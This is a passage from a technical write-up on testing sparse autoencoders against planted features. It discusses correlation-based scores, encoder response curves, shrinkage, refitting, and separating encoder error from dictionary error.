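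The choice of matching may not matter much for comparing whole methods. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) matched SAEs trained from different random seeds to each other, once by decoder direction and once by their average latent values on 50,000 images. They report the same ranking of seven methods either way, although in their table second and third place swap on one of the three scores, with small differences. These scores are averages over thousands of latents, so many individual matches could still be bad.

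For planted data, signed decoder cosine is the better default because it doesn't depend on which features occur together. Matching by activity can then be used as a check. Where the two methods choose different latents for a feature, the tester should plot both latents' response curves.

### Two scores called MCC

Papers often summarise the matched pairs with a mean correlation coefficient (MCC), but not all define it the same way. The name comes from work on separating mixed signals. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) computes the correlation between every true component and every recovered one, finds the best one-to-one pairing, and averages the correlations of the pairs.

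*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses the absolute Pearson correlation for latent values and applies the same formula to dictionary directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use MCC for the decoder cosine score, which doesn't involve latent values. Choi and colleagues call the cosine score DCS and reserve MCC for the Pearson correlation of the coefficients, with pairs matched by decoder direction. The difference is large enough to matter, since a TopK SAE on their baseline planted data gets a DCS of 0.98 and an MCC of 0.86.

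Even two coefficient correlations may not be comparable if the planted values have different distributions. O'Neill and colleagues draw theirs from a standard normal distribution, so half are negative, and 3 of 16 features are active in each sample. A ReLU latent can't be negative, so at best it matches every positive value exactly and is zero for the rest. Its correlation with the planted value is then 0.5/√(0.5 − 0.159 × 3/16) = 0.73, where 0.159 is 1/(2π). If the planted values were non-negative, a latent that matched every positive value exactly would have a correlation of 1.

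Each score also ignores some kinds of error:

- The decoder cosine score ignores the encoder, so it can't detect a latent that never fires.
- Pearson correlation ignores slope and offset. Recomputing the non-zero values for best reconstruction raised those of Bal's L1 SAE by 22.5% on average, and a uniform error of that size would leave the correlation unchanged.
- Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks of the values, ignores any monotone curve as well.

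Pearson correlation isn't a good test for curvature either. If intensities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the latent value is their square root, the correlation is still 0.98.

### How a constant gets a correlation of 0.97

Computing the correlation over all samples causes a bigger problem, because most of the variation then comes from whether the feature is present. The on/off latent from the earlier table, which outputs a constant m whenever its feature is present, shows how far this can go. For rare features its correlation was about 1/√(1 + v²), where v is the relative spread. For a feature present in a fraction p of samples, with mean intensity μ, the exact covariance is p(1 − p)mμ, and the variances of value and intensity are p(1 − p)m² and pμ²(1 + v² − p). The correlation is therefore

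r = √((1 − p)/(1 + v² − p))

With p = 0.02 and v = 0.25, this is √(0.98/1.0425) = 0.97, even though the latent's value doesn't show whether an occurrence is weak or strong.

These numbers are close to those of a real benchmark. In the baseline data of Choi and colleagues, each feature is active with probability 60/3,072, or about 0.02, and the relative spread is about 0.25. An SAE with perfect directions and on/off latents would therefore get a coefficient correlation of 0.97 on this data, well above the 0.86 of the trained TopK SAE. The lower score doesn't show that the trained latents carry less information about intensity, because it combines errors in intensity with missed detections and false alarms.

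Two more hypothetical latents with perfect detection show how little the score depends on intensity. The first outputs the true intensity plus random noise with the same standard deviation as the intensity. Its correlation with intensity is 1/√2 = 0.71 among samples where the feature is present, but √((1 + v² − p)/(1 + 2v² − p)) = √(1.0425/1.105) = 0.97 over all samples, the same as for the constant latent to two decimals. The second outputs 2μ − c when the feature is present, which reverses the order of the intensities. Its correlation over all samples is still (1 − v² − p)/(1 + v² − p) = 0.9175/1.0425 = 0.88.

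Switching to Spearman makes this worse. With 98% of the samples tied at zero, the constant latent's Spearman correlation over all samples is above 0.999.

### What to report

The solution is to score detection and intensity separately. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, also work in layers, starting with decoder cosine, then the precision and recall of the active latents, and only then the coefficient correlation. Their last layer still needs the correction above. A full procedure for planted intensities is:

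1. Match latents to features by signed decoder cosine, one-to-one and with a minimum similarity. Report the share of features without a match, and list any latents that are the closest match for several features.
2. On ordinary samples, report the precision and recall of each matched latent, counting the feature as present when c > 0 and the latent as firing when a > 0. On the stratified samples, report recall at each intensity level.
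3. Keep only the stratified samples where the feature is present, including those where the latent stayed at zero. Fit a straight line a ≈ sc + o by least squares, and report the slope s and the offset o.
4. On the same samples, report the Spearman correlation and the error against the identity line, which is the square root of the average of (a − c)².
5. Fit the best non-decreasing curve, called an isotonic fit, and report how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the straight line.

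From step 3 onwards, the tester has to include missed firings, where the feature is present but the latent outputs 0. Suppose intensities are uniform between 0 and 4, and a latent outputs the exact intensity from 2 upwards but 0 below that. If the tester drops the zeros, the slope is 1, the offset is 0 and the root-mean-square difference between value and intensity is 0, so the latent looks perfect. With the zeros included, the mean value is 1.5, the mean intensity is 2, the covariance is 5/3 and the variance of the intensity is 4/3. The slope is then 1.25, the offset is 1.5 − 1.25 × 2 = −1, and the root-mean-square difference is √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. Reporting the fit without the zeros as well helps show how much of the problem comes from missed firings.

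The regression should predict the latent's value from the planted intensity, because the intensity is known exactly. For the noisy latent above, this gives the correct slope of 1. Regressing intensity on value instead gives 0.5, because half the variance of the value is noise.

An isotonic fit is simple when the intensities come in fixed levels. The tester averages the latent values at each level and, wherever the average falls from one level to the next, pools those levels until the averages no longer fall. If the fitted line slopes upwards, the isotonic fit can't have a higher squared error than the line on the samples used for fitting, and the difference between their errors measures how much the response bends. The squared error against the identity line then splits into error from the wrong slope and offset, error from curvature, and scatter that no increasing curve can remove.

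The table below shows these scores for the illustrative response curves from the first section, with intensities 1 to 4 weighted equally. In the last row, the latent takes each of its two values half the time. The errors are mean squared errors.

| Response | Pearson | Spearman | Slope | Offset | Total error | From slope and offset | From curvature | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
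| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong slope | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong offset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Curved | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.30 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Not a function of c | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

For the curved response, the values are 1.6, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.0. The fitted line gives 1.76, 2.22, 2.68 and 3.14, so the average squared residual is 0.023. The isotonic fit passes through all four points, so all of the 0.023 comes from curvature. The other 0.37 of the error disappears if a user corrects the slope and offset. The wrong-slope latent has the largest total error in the table, but it is easy to fix. Most of the error in the bottom row would remain after any recalibration.

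An isotonic curve can fit noise in real samples, so the tester should fit both the line and the curve on the first held-out set and measure their errors on the second. The three parts then add up only approximately.

Each of these scores describes one feature, so averaging them can hide differences between features. An average Spearman correlation of 0.8 could mean 0.8 for every feature, or 1 for four fifths of the features and 0 for the rest. The tester should show the distribution across features and plot the error against firing probability to see whether rare features have larger errors.

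## The response curve each encoder should produce

The encoder's formula and the training loss together predict a response curve for each type of SAE. This curve is worth working out before running a test. An L1 SAE that underestimates every intensity by 0.2 may simply be at the minimum of its loss, but the same error in a TopK SAE would need another explanation.

### One feature under an L1 penalty

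Take a sample that contains a single feature at intensity c, and suppose the SAE has a latent with a decoder direction of length 1 that matches the feature's direction exactly. Ignoring biases, the activation is cd and the reconstruction is ad, so the loss is

(c − a)² + λa

Its derivative with respect to a is −2(c − a) + λ, which is zero at a = c − λ/2. Latent values can't be negative, so the best value is

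a = max(0, c − λ/2)

The penalty lowers every intensity by the same amount and removes those below λ/2 entirely. A ReLU encoder can produce this curve exactly by projecting onto d with a bias of −λ/2. With λ = 1, an intensity of 1 reads 0.5, which is the example Rajamanoharan and colleagues use to introduce shrinkage in the Gated SAE paper. With λ = 0.4, the shift is 0.2:

| Intensity c | Latent value a | Error |
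|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 10% |

Weak occurrences lose the largest share of their intensity. The strongest intensity here is 4 times the weakest, but its latent value is 6 times as large.

Correlation scores miss this error completely. Each latent value is its intensity minus 0.2, so the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1.

To predict the shift for a real SAE, the tester needs the exact loss used in the code. Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide the squared error by the number of dimensions n, so the loss for one feature is (c − a)²/n + λa and the shift is nλ/2. In 768 dimensions, a penalty weight λ of 0.001 gives a shift of 0.384. In some of their L1 runs, they also divide the squared error by the average length of the activations, which multiplies the shift by that length.

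The decoder bias can add to the shift for common features. Suppose a feature is present in a fraction p of samples, always at an intensity well above the shift. Training can move a small amount β of the feature's direction into the decoder bias, where the penalty doesn't apply. This lowers the average penalty by pλβ but adds (1 − p)β² to the average squared error, because the bias is also present in samples without the feature. The total loss is lowest at β = pλ/(2(1 − p)), which makes the total shift λ/(2(1 − p)). For a rare feature, this is still close to λ/2. For a feature present in 40% of samples, like the most common ones in SynthSAEBench, a λ of 0.4 gives a shift of 0.33 instead of 0.2.

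### The other encoders on the same feature

A JumpReLU SAE adds a fixed penalty λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its value. An active latent minimizes the loss by outputting the feature's intensity c, which leaves a loss of λ. If the latent is off, the loss is c². The latent should therefore output c when c is above √λ and zero otherwise. Training only approximates this because the threshold has no ordinary gradient, as Gao and colleagues point out.

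The Gated SAE's loss has three terms. The first is the squared error of the normal reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate reading g, which switches the latent on. The third is the squared error of another reconstruction, which uses the positive gate readings as latent values and a frozen copy of the decoder. Only the second and third terms train the gate's scale and bias, because the on/off step passes no gradient back. For one feature with intensity c, training the gate therefore minimises (c − g)² + λg. The minimum is at g = c − λ/2, so the latent turns on when c exceeds λ/2. The reading m, which sets the latent's size, is not penalised and can equal c.

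TopK has no penalty either. If the latent is among the k selected, the best value is c.

| Encoder | Best value for one feature | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, λ = 0.4 | max(0, c − 0.2) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Gated, λ = 0.4 | c if above 0.2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, λ = 0.4 | c if above 0.63, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| TopK | c if selected, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

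The table shows where to look for errors, but it can't be used to rank the three penalised SAEs because the same λ produces different amounts of sparsity in each. The L1 curve is below the identity line everywhere, while the Gated and JumpReLU curves differ from it only below their thresholds. A trained BatchTopK SAE has the same kind of curve as JumpReLU, but all its latents share one threshold. If that threshold is 0.8, a feature that never exceeds 1 is set to zero over most of its range.

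### Interference and the ReLU's steep slope

When other features are present, the encoder's reading along d is c plus interference, so it can be positive even when the feature is absent. A ReLU encoder can output zero on those samples only if its bias is negative enough. But the ReLU then outputs only the amount by which the reading exceeds the threshold, not the full reading.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is present half the time. The reading is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. With a threshold of 0, the latent fires on half the samples without the feature. A threshold of 1 reduces this to 16%, but it also lowers the latent's value for an average occurrence to 2 − 1 = 1. Doubling the slope brings that value back to 2, but then readings of 1.5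 and 2.5 become 1 and 3. A JumpReLU with the same threshold passes 1.5 and 2.5 through unchanged. They warn that they haven't tested this model empirically, and training may produce a different compromise.

The effect on the response curve is easiest to see with a few fixed intensities. Suppose a ReLU latent needs a threshold of 1, and its feature occurs equally often at intensities 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ignoring the scatter from interference, the slope with the lowest squared error is

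(1×0 + 2×1 + 3×2 + 4×3)/(0² + 1² + 2² + 3²) = 20/14 = 1.43

The latent values are then 0, 1.43, 2.86 and 4.29, which are too low for weak occurrences and too high for strong ones. Adding an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 lowers the best slope to 1.34 and the values to 0, 1.34, 2.69 and 4.03. The value at intensity 4 is now nearly right, because the steep slope and the penalty almost cancel there. A tester who used only strong examples would conclude that this SAE had no shrinkage.

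The L1 penalty also does little to prevent small false activations. With λ = 0.4, a false activation of 0.05 adds only 0.02 to the penalty, whereas it would add the full 0.4 in a JumpReLU SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that this is why many latents are clean at high values but noisy near zero.

### Blurred thresholds and moving cut-offs

Interference also changes the JumpReLU curve, because it pushes some weak occurrences over the threshold and others under it. The table shows a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 and normally distributed interference with a standard deviation of 0.5.

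| Intensity c | Share of samples where it fires | Average value, zeros included | Average value when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.03 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.20 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 1.38 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.98 | 2.03 |

With zeros included, the sharp jump becomes a smooth S-shape that reaches the identity line at about 2. With zeros excluded, the latent seems to overestimate weak intensities, because it fires only when interference pushes its value up. At an intensity of 0.5, its value is 1.26 when it fires. A Gated SAE should show the same pattern around its own threshold.

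In a TopK SAE, the cut-off changes from sample to sample. Suppose k = 2, feature directions don't overlap, and a feature has intensity 1.5. If the other two features in the sample have intensities 3 and 2, the latent's value is 0. If they have intensities 3 and 1, its value is 1.5. Without overlap, the value is accurate whenever the latent is selected, but selection depends on the other features in the sample. When a sample has fewer than k features, overlap can also give the latent a positive value although its feature is absent. For example, if the only feature present has intensity 3 and its direction has an inner product of 0.2 with d, the latent may be selected second, with a value of 0.6.

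Gao and colleagues replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training. At the same L0, the fixed threshold reconstructed as well as TopK when L0 was below the value used in training, but worse when it was above. So a tester can remove the moving cut-off from a TopK SAE without retraining it, but should report the result as a separate encoder, since the published SAE uses the original rule.

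### A slope below 1 without any penalty

Even without a penalty, the best reconstruction can require a slope below 1. Suppose the other latents reconstruct their features perfectly, so this latent only has to supply cd and its squared error is (c − a)². The encoder has no access to c, only to the reading y = c + interference. If the interference is independent of c and averages zero, the best straight line from y to c has the slope

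variance of c / (variance of c + variance of interference)

In statistics, this flattening is called regression dilution. For a SynthSAEBench feature without a parent, the intensity has a standard deviation of about 0.58 and the interference about 0.93, so the slope is 0.58²/(0.58² + 0.93²) = 0.28. The latent values cluster around the mean of 4.5. An intensity of 4 gives an average latent value of 4.36, and an intensity of 5 gives 4.64.

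A trained SAE may not go this far. If no latent reconstructs the other features, this latent can usefully reconstruct their contribution along d too, so its best value is y itself, with a slope of 1. SAEs with fewer latents than features are probably somewhere in between. The encoder also needs a bias to produce a flat line that starts high. The TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues has no separate encoder bias, so its line must pass through zero, which makes the best slope in this example 0.96.

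Interference lowers the slope less when intensities vary more, which is another reason to train on a wide range of intensities. With the same interference and intensities spread evenly between 0 and 5, the variance of c is 2.08, and the slope of the best-fit line rises from 0.28 to 0.71. Because interference alone can bring the slope below 1, a low slope is weak evidence for L1 shrinkage, which should appear as an offset in the isolated samples.

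### Diagnosing shrinkage from reconstructions

In 2024, Wright and Sharkey drew attention to the L1 problem in SAEs, which they called feature suppression and attributed to the penalty. According to Gao and colleagues, they tried to correct it by fine-tuning one scaling parameter per latent. However, a scaling parameter only partly corrects a constant shift. For the values 0.3, 0.8 and 1.8 in the first table, the best single factor is 1.15, which gives 0.34, 0.92 and 2.06. The weakest intensity is still 31% too low, and the strongest is now 3% too high. Adding 0.2 to each non-zero value would correct all three exactly.

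Real features have no known intensities, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues look for shrinkage in the reconstructions. They define the relative reconstruction bias γ as the number by which to divide all the reconstructions to minimise their squared error. It works out to

γ = E[‖x̂‖²]/E[x̂ · x]

where E is the average over samples. A γ of 1 means that no overall rescaling would help, and a γ below 1 indicates shrinkage. This is safer than comparing the lengths of x̂ and x, because an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input even with γ = 1. If such an SAE leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained, the root-mean-square length of its reconstructions is √0.8 = 0.89 times that of the inputs, without any shrinkage.

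In a one-layer language model and in Pythia-2.8B, γ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs and below 1 for L1 SAEs. In the one-layer model, the γ of the L1 SAEs fell further as the penalty increased. The tables for Gemma-7B show a similar pattern in many places. For the attention outputs of layer 20, an L1 SAE with an L0 of 10.8 had a γ of 0.72, one with an L0 of 330 had 0.90, and a Gated SAE with an L0 of 10.1 had 0.997. But some L1 SAEs had values well above 1, up to 2.18, and one Gated SAE reached 2.56. A γ above 1 means the reconstructions are too large, which the L1 penalty can't explain. In the L1 SAE with a γ of 2.18, fewer than 10% of the latents were still in use, so something else had probably gone wrong in training.

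γ has two drawbacks for testing latent values. First, it depends on feature intensity as well as the size of the shift. With a shift of 0.2, γ is 0.6 if every occurrence has intensity 0.5, and 0.9 if every occurrence has intensity 2. Second, γ can be 1 even when the response curve is wrong. The steep ReLU latent without a penalty outputs 0, 1.43, 2.86 and 4.29 for intensities 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its γ is exactly 1 because its slope already minimises the squared error.

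Rajamanoharan and colleagues also checked how much of the Gated SAE's advantage comes from removing shrinkage. They froze the encoder and decoder directions of an L1 SAE and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality with the Gated SAE, so most of the advantage seems to come from better directions.

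### The refitting test

Gao and colleagues measure shrinkage latent by latent, by checking whether other values would have given a better reconstruction:

1. Run the encoder on a batch of activations and record which latents are non-zero on each sample.
2. Freeze the decoder and this support.
3. Find the non-negative values of the recorded latents that minimise the squared error. They use projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that reduce the error and resets any negative value to zero after each step.
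4. Compare the new values with the encoder's, and the new squared error with the old one.

(Letting the support change as well would be re-optimisation, which is a different test.)

For the isolated feature under an L1 penalty, refitting raises 0.3, 0.8 and 1.8 back to 0.5, 1 and 2. When several latents are active, it also removes interference between them. In the first section's example, two features at intensity 3 whose directions have an inner product of 0.2 both read 3.6. Refitting solves a₁ + 0.2a₂ = 3.6 and 0.2a₁ + a₂ = 3.6, which gives 3 for both. With an inner product of −0.2, both would read 2.4 and refitting would raise them to 3. Because interference can raise or lower readings, its errors can average out over many samples, so refitting can improve the reconstruction a lot while barely changing the average latent value. When refitting corrects the shrinkage caused by a penalty,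 it raises latent values consistently.

In the language models tested, refitting raised the average latent value in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, where the changes were also smaller. Refitting noticeably improved reconstruction in both, but closed only part of the gap between them.

Bal repeated the test on the small network with 32 features, using an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE with similar L0 and 5,000 held-out activations:

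| SAE | L0 | Average change in non-zero values | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The L1 values were clearly too low for the best reconstruction. The TopK values had no consistent bias, but they were still inaccurate on individual samples, since changing them removed almost two thirds of the error.

Bal's other results suggest that good reconstruction after refitting is weak evidence that the latents are the right ones. Before refitting, SAEs with these settings had average losses of 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK over three training runs. If the percentages in the table applied to those averages, refitting would reduce the losses to 0.0013 and 0.0037, so the L1 SAEs would reconstruct better. Yet these L1 SAEs recovered only 77% of the 22 features that the network represents, while the TopK SAEs recovered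 all of them. The losses after refitting are rough estimates because the table comes from a single test of each SAE.

### Why a refitted value can still be wrong

Bal interprets the 22.5% as evidence that the penalty suppresses the features' true strengths. Bal is probably right about the direction of the error, since the L1 derivation predicts it. But refitting compares a latent value only with the value that reconstructs x best, so the error in the intensities may not be 22.5%.

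A result from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how large the difference can be. They analyse an SAE with no biases and no penalty, in which the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. It has at least as many latents as there are features. They also assume that features stored in superposition form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Under these assumptions, they derive an optimal solution in which the decoder directions equal the planted ones, plus unused latents. With unit-length directions and a ReLU, the latent value for feature i is then

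aᵢ = max(0, cᵢ + Σⱼ cⱼ dᵢ·dⱼ)

where the sum covers the other features. All the inner products in the sum are zero or negative within an opposite pair or a triangle, so other features can only lower the value. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking, and feature vanishing when the value reaches zero. Since there is no penalty, the cause is different from L1 shrinkage.

In the first example, three features have intensities 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. Their latent values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature's latent value is 80% too low and ranks below the weakest feature's. The reconstruction is still exact because the two opposite features contribute only their difference, 0.2, to the activation. Refitting would therefore change nothing and would give an error of zero.

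The paper's second example has three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with intensities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The latent values are 0.3, 0 and 0. As before, refitting leaves the active value at 0.3, but this time the reconstruction has a squared error of 0.03. This example also raises a doubt about the theorem, which allows three or more latents. Four latents pointing both ways along the plane's two axes would reconstruct every point in it exactly, so the paper's solution can't be optimal when four are available. The opposite-pair example doesn't have this problem.

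The assumptions also limit where the result applies. Cui and colleagues show that the latent values match the intensities when features are so rare that hardly any sample contains more than one. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions have both positive and negative inner products, so interference between them raises some values and lowers others. A tester reusing the formulas should also check which version of JumpReLU the code uses. The paper's proofs write it as ReLU(z − θ), which subtracts θ from every value, while the usual JumpReLU leaves values above θ unchanged.

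They trained two ReLU SAEs with 200 latents on 20-dimensional toy data with planted intensities, one with the ordinary reconstruction loss and one with a loss that weights higher-variance dimensions more heavily. The two reconstructed the activations about equally well, but when many features were active at once, the weighted version had a lower squared error against the planted intensities.

### Comparing both values with the planted intensity

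With planted data, the tester can record three numbers for each matched latent on each sample: the planted intensity c, the latent value a and the refitted value a*. The total error then splits into two parts:

a − c = (a − a*) + (a* − c)

The refitting test measures only a − a*. The rest of the error, a* − c, remains after refitting. The cases below all use unit-length directions.

| Case | c | a | a* | a − a* | a* − c |
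|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty with λ = 0.4, isolated feature | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Decoder direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the feature | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Intensity below a JumpReLU threshold | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Opposite feature at intensity 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Second feature present, but no latent for it | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

In the last case, refitting makes a correct value worse. Both features have intensity 3, and their directions have an inner product of 0.2. The first latent's encoder direction is orthogonal to the second feature and scaled so that the latent's value is exactly 3. No active latent represents the second feature, so refitting raises the first latent's value to 3.6 to account for part of it. The refitting test alone would count the 0.6 difference as shrinkage.

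The two parts can cancel, as they do in that case, so the tester should plot a and a* separately against c and fit a slope and an offset to each. If an L1 SAE has learned the right direction, then on the isolated samples a should have a slope of 1 and an offset of −λ/2, adjusted for how the code scales the loss, and a* should equal c wherever the latent fires.

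## Separating encoder error from dictionary error

Refitting does not explain the remaining error, a* − c. The wrong latents may be active, the decoder directions may differ from the planted ones, or the sample may contain too many features for any method to recover their intensities. The tester can distinguish these cases by replacing one part of the SAE at a time with a better version and measuring how much closer the values get to the planted intensities.

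### Four sets of values for the same samples

For each sample, the tester computes:

1. a, the latent values from the SAE as trained.
2. a*, the refitted values.
3. a_L, the re-optimised values on the learned dictionary. An optimiser picks both the support and the values, and ignores the encoder.
4. a_P, the re-optimised values on the planted dictionary. The optimiser is the same, but it works with the planted directions.

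For a matched latent and feature, the total error is then

a − c = (a − a*) + (a* − a_L) + (a_L − a_P) + (a_P − c)

| Difference | What the tester replaced | Likely fault if it is large |
|---|---|---|
| a − a* | Sizes of the active latents | Shrinkage, or interference in the encoder's readings |
| a* − a_L | Choice of active latents | The encoder activates the wrong latents |
| a_L − a_P | Dictionary | Wrong or missing decoder directions |
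| a_P − c | Nothing | Too many active features, noise, or a poor optimiser |

These differences can cancel, so the tester should also score each of the four sets against c directly.

For each activation, the optimiser minimises ½‖x − b − Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ‖² + λΣⱼ aⱼ over non-negative values. FISTA, a standard algorithm for this problem, repeatedly adjusts all the values to reduce the squared error, subtracts a small amount for the penalty and resets negative values to zero. The penalty causes shrinkage here too, so the tester should refit the values without it. The tester also has to choose λ, for example by matching the planted L0 on the first held-out set. If a_L has many more active latents than a, the extra latents may explain part of any improvement.

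### Why one encoder pass can miss the best values

An optimiser solves a new problem for every sample, while an encoder applies one learned formula to all of them. Statisticians call the second approach amortised inference, and the accuracy it loses is the amortisation gap. O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity always has this gap if there are more features than dimensions and a sample can contain two or more features. This holds even when there are enough dimensions for another method to recover every value.

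Their proof relies on the fact that the pre-activations can't span more dimensions than the activation has. For example, three planted directions could lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. To measure feature 1 exactly, latent 1 must give the same reading whether or not feature 2 or feature 3 is also present, so its encoder direction must be perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃. But d₂ and d₃ span the plane, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and a latent with a zero encoder direction can't respond to feature 1 either.

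Suppose the encoder and decoder directions both equal the planted ones, and features 1 and 2 have intensities 0.7 and 0.3. The inner product between the two features' directions is −0.5, so latent 1 is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. Latent 2 is 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 before the ReLU, which sets it to zero.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted intensity c | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| As trained, a | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
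| Refitted, a* | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Re-optimised, a_L and a_P | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Refitting changes nothing because latent 2 is off. Re-optimisation recovers both intensities, so the whole error comes from the encoder's choice of latents.

The optimiser must include a small sparsity penalty here. The three directions sum to zero, so the values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 would produce the same activation, but the penalty rules them out because their total is larger. Sparsity isn't enough for every dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on some inputs. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, exclude this for samples with at most k active features by requiring that no 2k or fewer directions can combine to give zero.

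Nelson and colleagues also propose a condition that can be checked on a trained SAE. The tester takes the latents that are active in either of two samples and checks whether combinations of their directions have roughly the length they would have if the directions were orthogonal. For two unit directions with an inner product of 0.2, the sum has a squared length of 2.4 and the difference 1.6, whereas both would be 2 if the directions were orthogonal. For two nearly identical directions, the difference is close to zero, and no optimiser can reliably divide an activation between them.

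*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bounds the error that can remain even with exact reconstruction and a correct dictionary. The upper bound depends on how much the directions overlap and how sparse the values are. The lower bound comes from instability between encoder and decoder. With a correct dictionary, decoding the true intensities gives the activation, so the encoder is accurate only if it returns those intensities. In the example, the true intensities are 0.7 and 0.3, but the encoder returns 0.55 and 0. The paper adds a self-consistency term to the training loss and reports better recovery on synthetic and real data. Self-consistency alone doesn't prove that the values are right, though, because decoding 0.55 and 0 and encoding the result gives the same wrong values.

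### How large the gap is in a small test

The proof shows that the gap exists but not how much it matters. O'Neill and colleagues measured it with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active in each sample. They separated the encoder from the dictionary in three experiments.

First they trained encoders to predict the planted values without a dictionary. A network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached a coefficient correlation about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder, so here the SAE encoder's simple form caused the gap. Then they supplied the planted dictionary and trained only the encoder. Networks with a hidden layer again did better, by nearly 10%, and re-optimisation scored highest.

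In the last experiment, every method learned its own dictionary from 1,024 training samples. Re-optimising the values on the SAE's dictionary now gave about the same correlation as the SAE encoder. Sparse coding, which also optimises each sample's values during training, scored over 10% higher than the other methods and learned better directions. The gap between encoders was wider in a larger run with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

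Part of the advantage of re-optimisation may come from the negative planted values, because its formula allows negative values and a ReLU latent can't produce them. This limits even an otherwise perfect ReLU latent to a correlation of 0.73. The two kinds of encoder can be compared more fairly with each other because both end in the same nonlinearity.

### Re-optimisation with good and bad dictionaries

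Choi and colleagues ran a much larger test in October 2026, with non-negative intensities. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active per sample, and trained each SAE for five passes over a million samples. Then they froze the dictionary and re-optimised the values. In the table, each arrow goes from the encoder's values to the re-optimised ones.

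| Encoder | Planted features | Decoder cosine score | Coefficient correlation | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 → 0.975 | 0.659 → 0.885 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 → 0.962 | 0.633 → 0.872 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 → 0.672 | 0.434 → 0.585 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 → 0.168 | 0.268 → 0.249 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 → 0.947 | 0.812 → 0.920 |
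| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 → 0.669 | 0.646 → 0.699 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 → 0.048 | 0.403 → 0.427 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.400 → 0.423 |

With 3,072 features, both SAEs learned nearly the right directions, and most of the shortfall in correlation came from the encoder. With 12,288 features, the directions were wrong and re-optimisation barely helped. The TopK SAEs with 9,216 and 12,288 features reconstructed slightly better after re-optimisation, but the correlation was the same to three decimal places, so better reconstruction is weak evidence of better values.

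The number of active latents also changed for the ReLU SAEs. With 9,216 features, it rose from 62.5 to 92.8 per sample, so the gain from 0.555 to 0.672 combines the effects of better values and a larger set of active latents.

The correlation of 0.975 doesn't prove that the re-optimised values follow intensity, since the on/off latents from earlier would score 0.97 on this data. With perfect directions, those latents would also explain about 1 − 0.0625/1.0425 = 94% of the variance, more than any SAE in the table. The improvement from 0.833 to 0.975 could come almost entirely from activating the right latents. The table has no refitted values, so we can't use it to separate errors in the size of the values from errors in which latents are active. Scoring only the samples where the feature is present, at all four stages, would separate these errors and show whether the values follow intensity.

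### Training without an encoder

Choi and colleagues suspected that inaccurate values during training also damage the dictionary, since each update to a decoder direction depends on the current latent values. Their alternative, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run FISTA on every activation in the batch with the current dictionary.
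2. Refit the non-zero values without the penalty.
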